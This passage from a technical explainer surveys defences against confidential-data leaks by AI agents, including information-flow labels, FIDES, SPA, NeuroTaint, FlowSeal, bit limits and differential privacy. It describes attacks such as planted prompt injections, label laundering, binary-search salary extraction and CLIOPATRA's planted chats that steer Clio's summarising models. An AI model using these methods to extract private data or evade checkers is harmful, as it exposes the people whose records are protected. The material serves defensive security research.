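FIDES did worse on travel because the policy let many travel tools run even after the model had read untrusted text, so hiding that text had no benefit. GPT-4o also often handled the placeholders badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's travel score rose to 68%. Current models would probably do better.

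These results provide little evidence about the budget planner. In the tests, FIDES hid values because they were untrusted, never because they were confidential, and every attack came from planted text. The payroll walk-through follows the published algorithm, but nobody has measured how well an agent works when it can't see the confidential half of a database.

Hiding data can also lead to bad decisions that break no rule. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. When FIDES hid the transaction's description, the model judged the transaction suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success. A payroll agent might similarly guess at an explanation for an average when it can't see the inputs.

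### Label creep

If the payroll officer's agent reveals Dana's salary to its model in the morning, the context is labeled payroll from then on. In the afternoon, the officer asks for a notice about the office's holiday hours. The notice has nothing to do with salaries, but it may go only to payroll staff because the agent wrote it in a payroll context. This problem, in which one restricted row restricts everything the agent writes afterward, is known as label creep.

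Labels are hard to track through a language model because it mixes everything in its context, whereas a conventional program that adds two numbers shows which inputs its result depends on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this tracking an open problem and explains that, for now, the safe course is to give the output every label found in the input. Eventually all the data carries every label, and the labels stop being useful. Someone at the company would then probably start approving every blocked message or switch the checks off.

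FIDES delays this by hiding values from the model, but only until the model has to read one. Finer labels also help. If the company labels the whole staff directory as payroll data because one column contains job grades, looking up a phone number taints the agent. Labelling only that column avoids this.

Other remedies try to keep labels narrow even when an agent handles restricted data, and each fails in a different way. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that identifies which messages influenced an answer, then has the model generate the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer takes only their labels. For the holiday notice, the method should discard the salary row and produce a public notice. If it wrongly discards a useful message, the answer gets worse, but its label is still correct because the model generated it without that message.

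A subtler risk is that the planner could learn something from whether an answer arrives, much as it could from refusals that depend on the data. Suppose the agent has to say whether a department's budget needs attention. If the salaries are ordinary, they may not influence the answer, which is then public. If one is unusually high, it influences the answer, which the system then withholds.

### Checking the plan before reading

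*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) avoids a shared context. As in CaMeL, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, but it uses a much smaller language with only six kinds of step. A step can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, have an isolated model interpret some text, display something, choose between two branches, or loop over a list. Plans can't do arithmetic or run arbitrary code, so the plan shows what each step depends on.

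A checker then computes the label of every value in the plan before the value exists. If a tool call would break the policy, the checker rejects the whole plan, and the model doesn't get another try. SPA treats items that the user may not see less strictly, replacing them with a redaction mark and displaying the rest.

SPA labels individual values, so a payroll row taints only what the plan computes from it. A plan that fetches the salaries and separately sends the headcount would pass. SPA also stores results with their labels between conversations. A later plan gets only a description of a stored result, and if it retrieves the result, the original label comes with it. An average computed before Dana's move would therefore still be labeled payroll a month later.

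With GPT-5.4 nano, SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks without the label checks but only 29.0% with them. The checker rejected about 53% of all runs, mostly because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that accepts only trusted data. Many ordinary tasks require this, such as paying an invoice into the account printed on it. Writing the plan before reading anything had already stopped nearly all attacks, and the checks reduced the number that succeeded from 4 in 949 runs to none.

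A test with tasks spread over several requests gave a similar result. With the checks, task completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%, and the attack success rate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack was a weak test of instructions that lie dormant in memory.

These figures may be too pessimistic for the budget planner, because most of the rejections protected against untrusted data, while the planner's question raises a confidentiality issue. The company could keep the confidentiality labels and apply the trust labels only to tools that can do damage, such as email.

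### Tracing influence afterwards

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which analyzes an agent's log after the agent has finished and does not block anything. It builds a graph of where each piece of text came from, including text that the agent saved to memory in one session and retrieved in another. For each sensitive action, such as sending an email, it checks whether any marked source influenced the action.

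NeuroTaint starts with the evidence that is easiest to check. It adds a unique code to text from a marked source, and if the code appears in the agent's email, the text clearly reached the email. Otherwise, it looks for shared wording, then for similar meaning, first across the whole source and then passage by passage. If it still finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had been replaced with something neutral. It infers influence from the text and the language model's answer, without examining the agent model's internal workings.

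Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, marked data influences a sensitive action.

| | NeuroTaint | Their FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows missed, of 200 | 13 | 92 |
| False alarms, of 200 | 16 | 106 |

The comparison is unfair to FIDES. The baseline treats any path from a source to an action as evidence of a flow, whereas the real FIDES is meant to prevent flows, so overcaution is more acceptable. The baseline also flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses. NeuroTaint's own figures are more informative, though they come from its designers' benchmark.

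Ten of its 13 misses involved text that the agent had reworded several times or stored for later. In the other three, the data changed what the agent did without appearing in the result. Most false alarms came from messages on the same topic as a restricted source, or from facts the model could have supplied without that source. It might miss a rewording such as "one person earns far more than the rest."

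NeuroTaint's miss rate of 6.5% would be poor for a tool meant to block leaks, but it is low enough for a useful audit. The payroll company could run NeuroTaint over a month of logs to find out where salary data goes, then tighten the rules there. However, NeuroTaint flags an email only after it has been sent, so it can't stop the email.

### When the action gives the secret away

An agent can reveal a salary by what it chooses to do, even if everything it sends is public. Suppose the payroll officer has two approved notices on file and tells the agent to send the planner "Budget under review" if anyone in the department earns more than 75 thousand, and "Budget unchanged" otherwise. Dana earns 80 thousand, so the planner receives "Budget under review". Someone who knows the instruction learns that at least one salary is above 75 thousand.

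This is an implicit flow. FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover it, because explicit secrecy compares only runs in which the agent takes the same steps. Costa and colleagues' example confidentiality policy checks the label on the notice, which is public, but not the label on the decision to send it. They chose the weaker guarantee deliberately. Ruling out implicit flows would essentially forbid an agent that has read anything secret from taking any action an outsider can see.

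SPA does track them. When a plan chooses between branches, each step in either branch takes on the label of the condition. If pc is the label of the circumstances in which a step runs, then inside the branches

pc′ = pc ⊔ label(condition).

Here the condition depends on payroll data, so sending either notice counts as sending payroll data, and the checker rejects the plan. The two-variable trick that gets past CaMeL also fails, because SPA's checker labels both branches, including the one that won't run, and a branch can't change a variable defined outside it.

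SPA also accepts or rejects a plan before it reads any salaries, so a rejection can't reveal what anyone earns. But it stops when a tool fails or returns data in the wrong form, so errors could still leak information.

Some implicit flows are useful and intended. The officer may well want the planner to know that the budget is under review, but SPA would block the notice. NeuroTaint would instead let the notice go out and might report the influence later. It detected 37 of the 40 benchmark cases in which data affected only the agent's choice of action.

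### Letting the average out

No system that follows the two basic rules can answer the planner's original question, because the permitted average is computed from forbidden salaries. Any labelled system that reports statistics therefore needs declassification, which here means a rule that lowers the average's label from payroll to public. The company declassifies averages when it builds a database view that returns only averages and labels the output public.

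The rule's safety depends on its wording. Suppose the company declares all output of the averaging tool public. An agent could then give the tool a list containing only Dana's salary, or five copies of it, and the result, 80 thousand, would be labelled public. *A Model for Delimited Information Release* calls this a laundering attack, which uses a declassification rule to reveal more than its author intended.

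Delimited release, the property defined in that paper, prevents such attacks by fixing what a rule releases. It works like the relaxed version of noninterference. If the rule releases the average of the five original salaries, two payrolls with the same average must look the same to the planner. The laundering attack fails this test because it would report a different figure if Dana earned 62 thousand and the payroll's average stayed the same. The company should attach the exception to one fixed query on the stored table, and never to an operation that an agent can apply to data it chooses.

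Even a perfectly worded exception doesn't prevent the subtraction problem. Once the company has released the average salary with and without Dana, both averages are labeled public. Under the first rule, anything the planner's agent computes from them is also labeled public, including Dana's salary. The labels are applied correctly at every step, so preventing this leak requires query auditing.

Someone also has to decide when an exception applies. Costa and colleagues point out that planted text can't trigger an exception if the system allows exceptions only in a trusted context. That helps against the contractor but not the planner, whose requests FIDES treats as trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that a signature proves where a document came from but not that it is safe, so the company shouldn't relax a label just because it recognises the sender.

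### A checker outside the conversation

Code can decide whether to release an average because an average is easy to define, but no formula can define which sentences in an email reveal a medical diagnosis. FlowSeal, the defence Shim and colleagues designed against their shared-editing, selective-deletion and split-channel attacks, uses labels to decide when to check and a language model to do the checking.

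Before the agent starts work, FlowSeal registers the owner and permitted recipients of each private record, often using existing access lists. Code outside the model then intercepts every tool call. When the agent reads a private record, the code notes it. When the agent tries to write or share anything, the code checks the destination. It always allows trusted recipients and blocks blacklisted ones. For anyone else, it sends the proposed text and the relevant private records to a separate model, which answers only "safe" or "blocked". The attacker's story never becomes part of that model's instructions, and the agent can't skip the check by deciding that a shared page is harmless.

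Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a private record can reach an outsider unless the checker wrongly answers "safe". The proof guarantees when the check happens, but the hardest part, judging whether the information is safe to share, is still left to a model.

Across eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of private items. It leaked 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2% under the three new attacks, which had defeated the consent procedure. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. The simple consent rule, the best of the other defences on this measure, completed 75.9% but leaked far more. In a live test with Gmail and Notion, FlowSeal leaked nothing to the selective-deletion attack.

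The researchers also removed one part at a time and repeated the shared-editing attack.

| Version of FlowSeal | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No instructions to the agent about the controls | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker replaced by "always safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker replaced by "always blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |

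Interception does little without a good checker. FlowSeal leaks almost as much as with no interception if the checker approves everything, and it is useless if the checker blocks everything. The low leakage therefore still depends on a model's judgement, though the question is narrower and an attacker has much less opportunity to influence the answer. Shim and colleagues report that rewording a private fact is still the main way to get it past the checker. They also suggest that an attacker might split one fact across several messages, each harmless by itself.

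The 72.4% figure makes FlowSeal look somewhat more useful than it is, because none of those tasks required private information. When the requests were legitimate and the owner was willing to consent, FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of the requested items, while the other defences shared between 61.0% and 85.6%. FlowSeal's agent asked for consent less often, so it frequently never got as far as sharing.

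These tests exclude prompt injection. This omission matters because the checker reads whatever the agent proposes to send, so an attacker who got text into that message could try to give the checker instructions. FIDES is stronger on this point. Shim and colleagues say that it uses a language model for enforcement, but in Costa and colleagues' design ordinary code compares the labels, so this step has no language model for planted text to manipulate.

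The payroll company could combine fixed rules for numbers with a FlowSeal-style check for free text. It would have to handle the average separately, because FlowSeal's checker has instructions to block anything derived from a protected record, including a summary such as "the average is 60 thousand".

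## Limiting what an answer can carry

FlowSeal's checker has to interpret a message to judge whether it reveals a salary. A program can instead limit how much a message can contain, regardless of its meaning. The data agent may then read all five salaries, because the limit applies only to what the agent sends. Reid and colleagues point out that ambiguous language weakens filters on an agent's output, but that these filters are still useful as a last line of defence on structured fields.

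### Counting the bits

Suppose the data agent may answer only "yes" or "no". Each answer selects one of two possibilities, which is one bit of information. An answer with *k* possible values carries at most

log₂ *k* bits.

A whole number from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, and an average in whole thousands, from 0 to 127, carries at most 7. Free text carries far more. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, six tokens are enough to encode all five salaries to the dollar.

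The limit holds even if planted text completely controls the agent, because software discards everything except a permitted answer. But each yes-or-no answer can reveal one bit, so repeated questions can reveal much more. Seventeen answers can distinguish 2¹⁷ = 131,072 values, enough to identify any whole-dollar salary below $131,072. The planner first asks whether Dana earns at least $65,536. The answer is yes, so the planner tries $98,304, the middle of the remaining range, and then $81,920. Both answers are no, so Dana earns between $65,536 and $81,919. Fourteen more questions identify the salary as $80,000.

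The limit is an average over the possible answers, so the answer to a lucky guess can reveal more than the limit. If the planner asks whether Dana earns exactly 80,000, a "yes" reveals the exact salary. A single bit can also be enough to reveal a sensitive fact, such as whether Dana is on a performance plan.

The count of possible responses has to include everything the planner can observe. An agent that can give either of two answers or refuse has three possible responses, which carry up to 1.6 bits. A delay that varies with the data adds more information.

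### A model as a trusted third party

Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They could both tell a friend they trust, who would name the richer one and forget the figures. Secure multi-party computation does this without the friend, by having the two exchange encrypted messages and learn only the result. It works well for precisely defined calculations but is very slow for a language model, with one system needing about five minutes per token.

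In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues propose that a capable model take the friend's place. The two sides agree in advance on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. Here, the permitted outputs are "first" and "second". The model must keep nothing between uses, and both sides must be able to verify that the agreed model and prompt are running. In another example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores private data unsafely. The model reads the business's code and database but can output only "YES" or "NO".

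A model without memory can't repeat Dana's salary in somebody else's conversation, but it also can't detect that it is answering the twelfth of 17 questions. The planner does have a memory, so a program outside the model has to count the questions.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography because they depend on assumptions about the model and its surroundings. They also found that Gemini 1.5 Flash was often wrong when checking whether colourings of random graphs were valid, meaning that no two connected points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised just 14% of the valid colourings. It wrote correct code for the check more often, which suggests leaving exact calculations to ordinary programs. Current models would do much better.

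Duddu and He built the first working version, described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026). It runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't read. The hardware can also sign an attestation that proves to outsiders which program is running.

Their system allows free-text answers, so it drops the limit on bits. Instead, they train the model to resist attempts to extract private details, and a second model checks each answer and rewrites any it flags. The table shows how often answers to questions about a private document revealed sensitive details, including in paraphrase. Adversarial questions are attempts to extract the details, and indirect ones are requests to describe them or spell them out.

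| Model | Adversarial, no safeguards | Adversarial, all safeguards | Indirect, no safeguards | Indirect, all safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 100% | 3% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 1% | 49% | 5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 2% | 66% | 3% |

The answers were almost as accurate with the safeguards as without them. An answer that took 2 to 3 seconds without them took 10 to 12 seconds with the check, and about 40 seconds if it needed rewriting. Attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time.

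The true leakage is probably higher than the figures Duddu and He report, which they call a lower bound because they counted only details that an automatic detector had marked as sensitive. Qwen3-8B both checked the answers and looked for paraphrased leaks, so it may well have missed the same things in both roles. They excluded attacks on the hardware, such as measuring its power use or timing.

An agent that can speak freely in a secure environment also has to know whether it is in one. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models negotiate with an investor on behalf of an inventor. In a secure environment, the details of the invention disappear if the negotiation fails, so the inventor's agent can safely reveal them. Another model scored each reply from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (full disclosure).

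| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| The environment is secure | 0.45 |
| The environment is secure, and the attestation check passes | 0.47 |
| The environment is secure, but the attestation check fails | 0.09 |

Every model disclosed less after a failed check, but a successful check had mixed effects, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 and lowering GPT-4o's by 0.53. An unsupported sentence in the prompt increased disclosure by almost half, which is more worrying because an attacker can write such a sentence too. None of the 2,000 runs took place in secure hardware, and the check was a simulated tool. At the payroll company, ordinary software should verify the attestation before releasing any salaries to the environment, so that their release does not depend on the agent's judgment.

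### Differential privacy

A seven-bit answer can still depend heavily on one person. Differential privacy limits that dependence by adding random noise. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible answers,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. When ε is 1, no answer can be more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely with one version of Dana's record as with another. Suppose the planner knows everyone else's salary and thinks Dana is equally likely to earn 60 or 80 thousand. After one answer, the planner can be at most 73% sure of either salary.

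The usual way to achieve this for an average is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and makes large errors increasingly rare. Its scale, which is also the average size of the error, is the most that one person can change the result, divided by ε. Suppose the company counts any salary above 100,000 as 100,000. One person can then change the average of *n* salaries by at most 100,000/*n*, so

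scale = 100,000 / (*n*ε).

| People in the average | Noise scale when ε = 1 | Error exceeded one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 | About 60,000 |
| 50 | 2,000 | About 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 20 | About 60 |

The planner could easily receive 40 or 80 thousand as the average for Dana's department, which is useless for a budget. For 5,000 people, the same protection would have almost no effect on the average. A better formula wouldn't help the small department, because any accurate average of five salaries depends heavily on each of them. The exact average that the company's rule permits provides no differential privacy.

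The noise stops the subtraction attack. If the planner gets one noisy average with Dana and another without, each with ε = 1, its estimate of Dana's salary is off by 150,000 on average. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack or guessing what the planner already knows.

Repeated questions weaken the privacy guarantee, because the values of ε add up. If the planner could ask for the same average 100 times, with fresh noise each time, the mean of the answers would typically be within a few thousand of the truth. The total ε would be 100, which guarantees practically no privacy. The company therefore has to set a budget for the total ε. If the budget is 1 and the planner wants ten different statistics, each gets an ε of 0.1. The noise scale then rises to 200,000 for five people and 200 for 5,000. Once the budget is used up, the system has to stop answering new questions about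 those records.

The system can store an answer and repeat it without further privacy loss, but it has to count each new question about an overlapping group against the privacy budget. The privacy guarantee holds only if the system adds the noise in ordinary code and releases only the noisy answer.

### Release checks in research environments

Medical researchers have long faced the payroll company's problem on a larger scale. Trusted research environments let approved researchers analyse individual health, tax or census records inside a secure system, but take out only results that staff have checked. According to SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation* (2023), two members of staff typically review each result. Researchers state how many people each figure is based on, and the staff check that this number meets a minimum. Checking one result should take minutes, but in some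 facilities researchers wait up to ten days because of the queue.

SACRO, a British project, uses fixed rules to automate the first review, while people oversee the process. It reports that researchers most often ask for exceptions because of small groups or the risk of subtraction, the same two problems the planner has.

In *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues divide results into "safe" and "unsafe" statistics. Regression coefficients usually don't reveal anyone's record and need little checking, while a table of counts needs checking every time. Machine-learning models don't fit this system well because they can have millions of parameters, too many to inspect by hand, and some types store actual training records.

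In April 2026, UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers, discovered that people were offering de-identified participant data for sale on a Chinese consumer website. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) explains that researchers could download their results from a controlled platform, but nothing screened those downloads for individual records. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. It closed the platform until it could introduce checks. It expected to do these by hand at first and planned an automated system for early 2027. A notice for the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) describes a staged reopening.

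Some researchers now want to use AI agents inside these environments. In a post for DARE UK, a research-data programme, a team led from University College London proposes running downloadable models there, so that no data goes to an outside provider. The best models the team tested completed up to 87.9% of data-preparation tasks. Smaller models more often wrote code that ran but gave wrong results. The test measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the agents would put private records into their output.

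Policies on models are still cautious. UK LLC (2026), which runs one of these environments, doesn't let researchers bring AI models in or take them out. In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026) propose basing the checks on how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could cause. They also propose attacking each model before release to see what it reveals.

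An agent also changes who has a reason to cheat. Ritchie and colleagues note that most researchers gain nothing by hiding a record in a result, because they can already see the data. The exception is a user who submits code and receives results without seeing the data. Ritchie and colleagues consider the practical risk low, because checking the code would expose the trick. The budget planner is in that user's position, so the company should check the data agent's queries as well as its answers.

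### Clio and CLIOPATRA

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, relies on language models for much of this checking. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, designed it to study how people use Claude without anyone having to read their conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A small model describes each chat in a short note, leaving out personal details.
2. Ordinary software groups similar notes and discards groups that are too small.
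3. A larger model writes a title and summary for each remaining group.
4. Another model rates how well each summary protects privacy, and Clio removes those that score badly.

In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic says its testing confirmed that the results contain no identifiable private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested that kind of claim on their own copy of Clio.

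Their attacker wants to learn which disease a particular person discussed with the chatbot. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, as well as which models Clio uses and its minimum group size. The attacker also has a list of possible diseases and can read the published summaries, create accounts and add chats.

Suppose the minimum is 50. The attacker plants 49 chats that mention the known details, so that Clio groups them with the target's chat. Each also instructs the first model to leave the text intact and the second to include the disease in its summary. If the target's chat joins the group, the group has 50 members and Clio summarises it. Otherwise, Clio discards the group. The attacker can thus use a rule meant to hide individuals in a crowd to detect when the target is present.

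Annamalai and colleagues attacked 100 invented medical chats, each mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. Guessing from the known details alone identified the disease 22% of the time. The table shows the results for copies of Clio running different models. The first two attacks guess when they find nothing, while the cautious attack gives no answer.

| Models running Clio | Simple text search | Language model reads the summaries | Cautious attack gives an answer |
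|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% |
| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% |

The cautious attack was wrong only once, with Qwen. The paper's headline figure of 65% also comes from Qwen. The 17% figure for Claude is more relevant to Anthropic's system, but even at that rate the attacker learned some people's diseases with near certainty.

More chats make the attack harder. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, the cautious attack on the Claude version found the disease in 2% of cases, again without a mistake.

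Annamalai and colleagues ran the privacy rating on 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score. The rating model's reasoning was that age and gender are common facts and that the summaries contained no names. A human reviewer might do better, but a stealthier version of the attack hides the disease in an innocent-looking summary about a paper on that disease's link with covid-19.

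Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk from such attacks, commented on how feasible this one was, and said it was exploring better filtering and restricted access. In August 2026, it published results from a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. Staff reviewed every open-ended summary by hand, a process that Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes as slow and resource-intensive.

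Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. It describes planting chats as possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know the study's question or dates in advance, and the chats would have to get through random sampling, the minimum group size, and both automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details beforehand, and that malicious users already send chatbots huge numbers of messages.

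Anthropic's point about sampling is strong. If a study includes one chat in a thousand, an attacker needs to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and can't raise the target's own one-in-a-thousand chance of being included. The Imperial specialists worked from finished summaries and planted nothing, so their audit doesn't test this attack. But the failure of the privacy rating matters regardless of how private details reach a summary.

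Annamalai and colleagues also attacked URANIA, a similar system with differential privacy. With Claude models, the cautious attack's answers were right 48% of the time when ε was 25 and 65% when it was 50, compared with 100% against Clio. An ε of 25 allows one record to make a result 72 billion times as likely, so the formal guarantee is weak. The added noise still helped in practice because it sometimes put the wrong disease into a summary. URANIA's summaries are also less useful than Clio's, and it protects each chat separately, so someone who discusses an illness in many chats gets less protection.

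### Choosing a limit

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of answers | At most log₂ *k* bits per answer, even from a compromised agent | No explanations | A program counts every answer, refusal and delay |
| Model in sealed hardware | The machine's operator can't read the data; limits on what answers reveal are only measured | About 10 to 40 seconds per answer in Duddu and He's system | The hardware is secure and the checking model recognises paraphrases |
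| Differential privacy | A limit on any one person's influence, whatever the attacker knows | Useless figures for small groups, and a budget that runs out | The company chooses a small ε and counts every release |
| Human release checks | No mathematical guarantee | Staff time, and waits of up to ten days | Reviewers recognise risky results and know what the company has already released |
| Clio's layers of models | No mathematical guarantee | Less detail, plus human review before outside release | Attackers can't get their chats grouped with the target's |

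The payroll company could automatically release noisy averages for divisions with thousands of employees. For a department of five, it has to choose between an accurate average and strong protection for Dana. If it chooses accuracy, a payroll officer could approve each release after comparing it with earlier averages for the same people.
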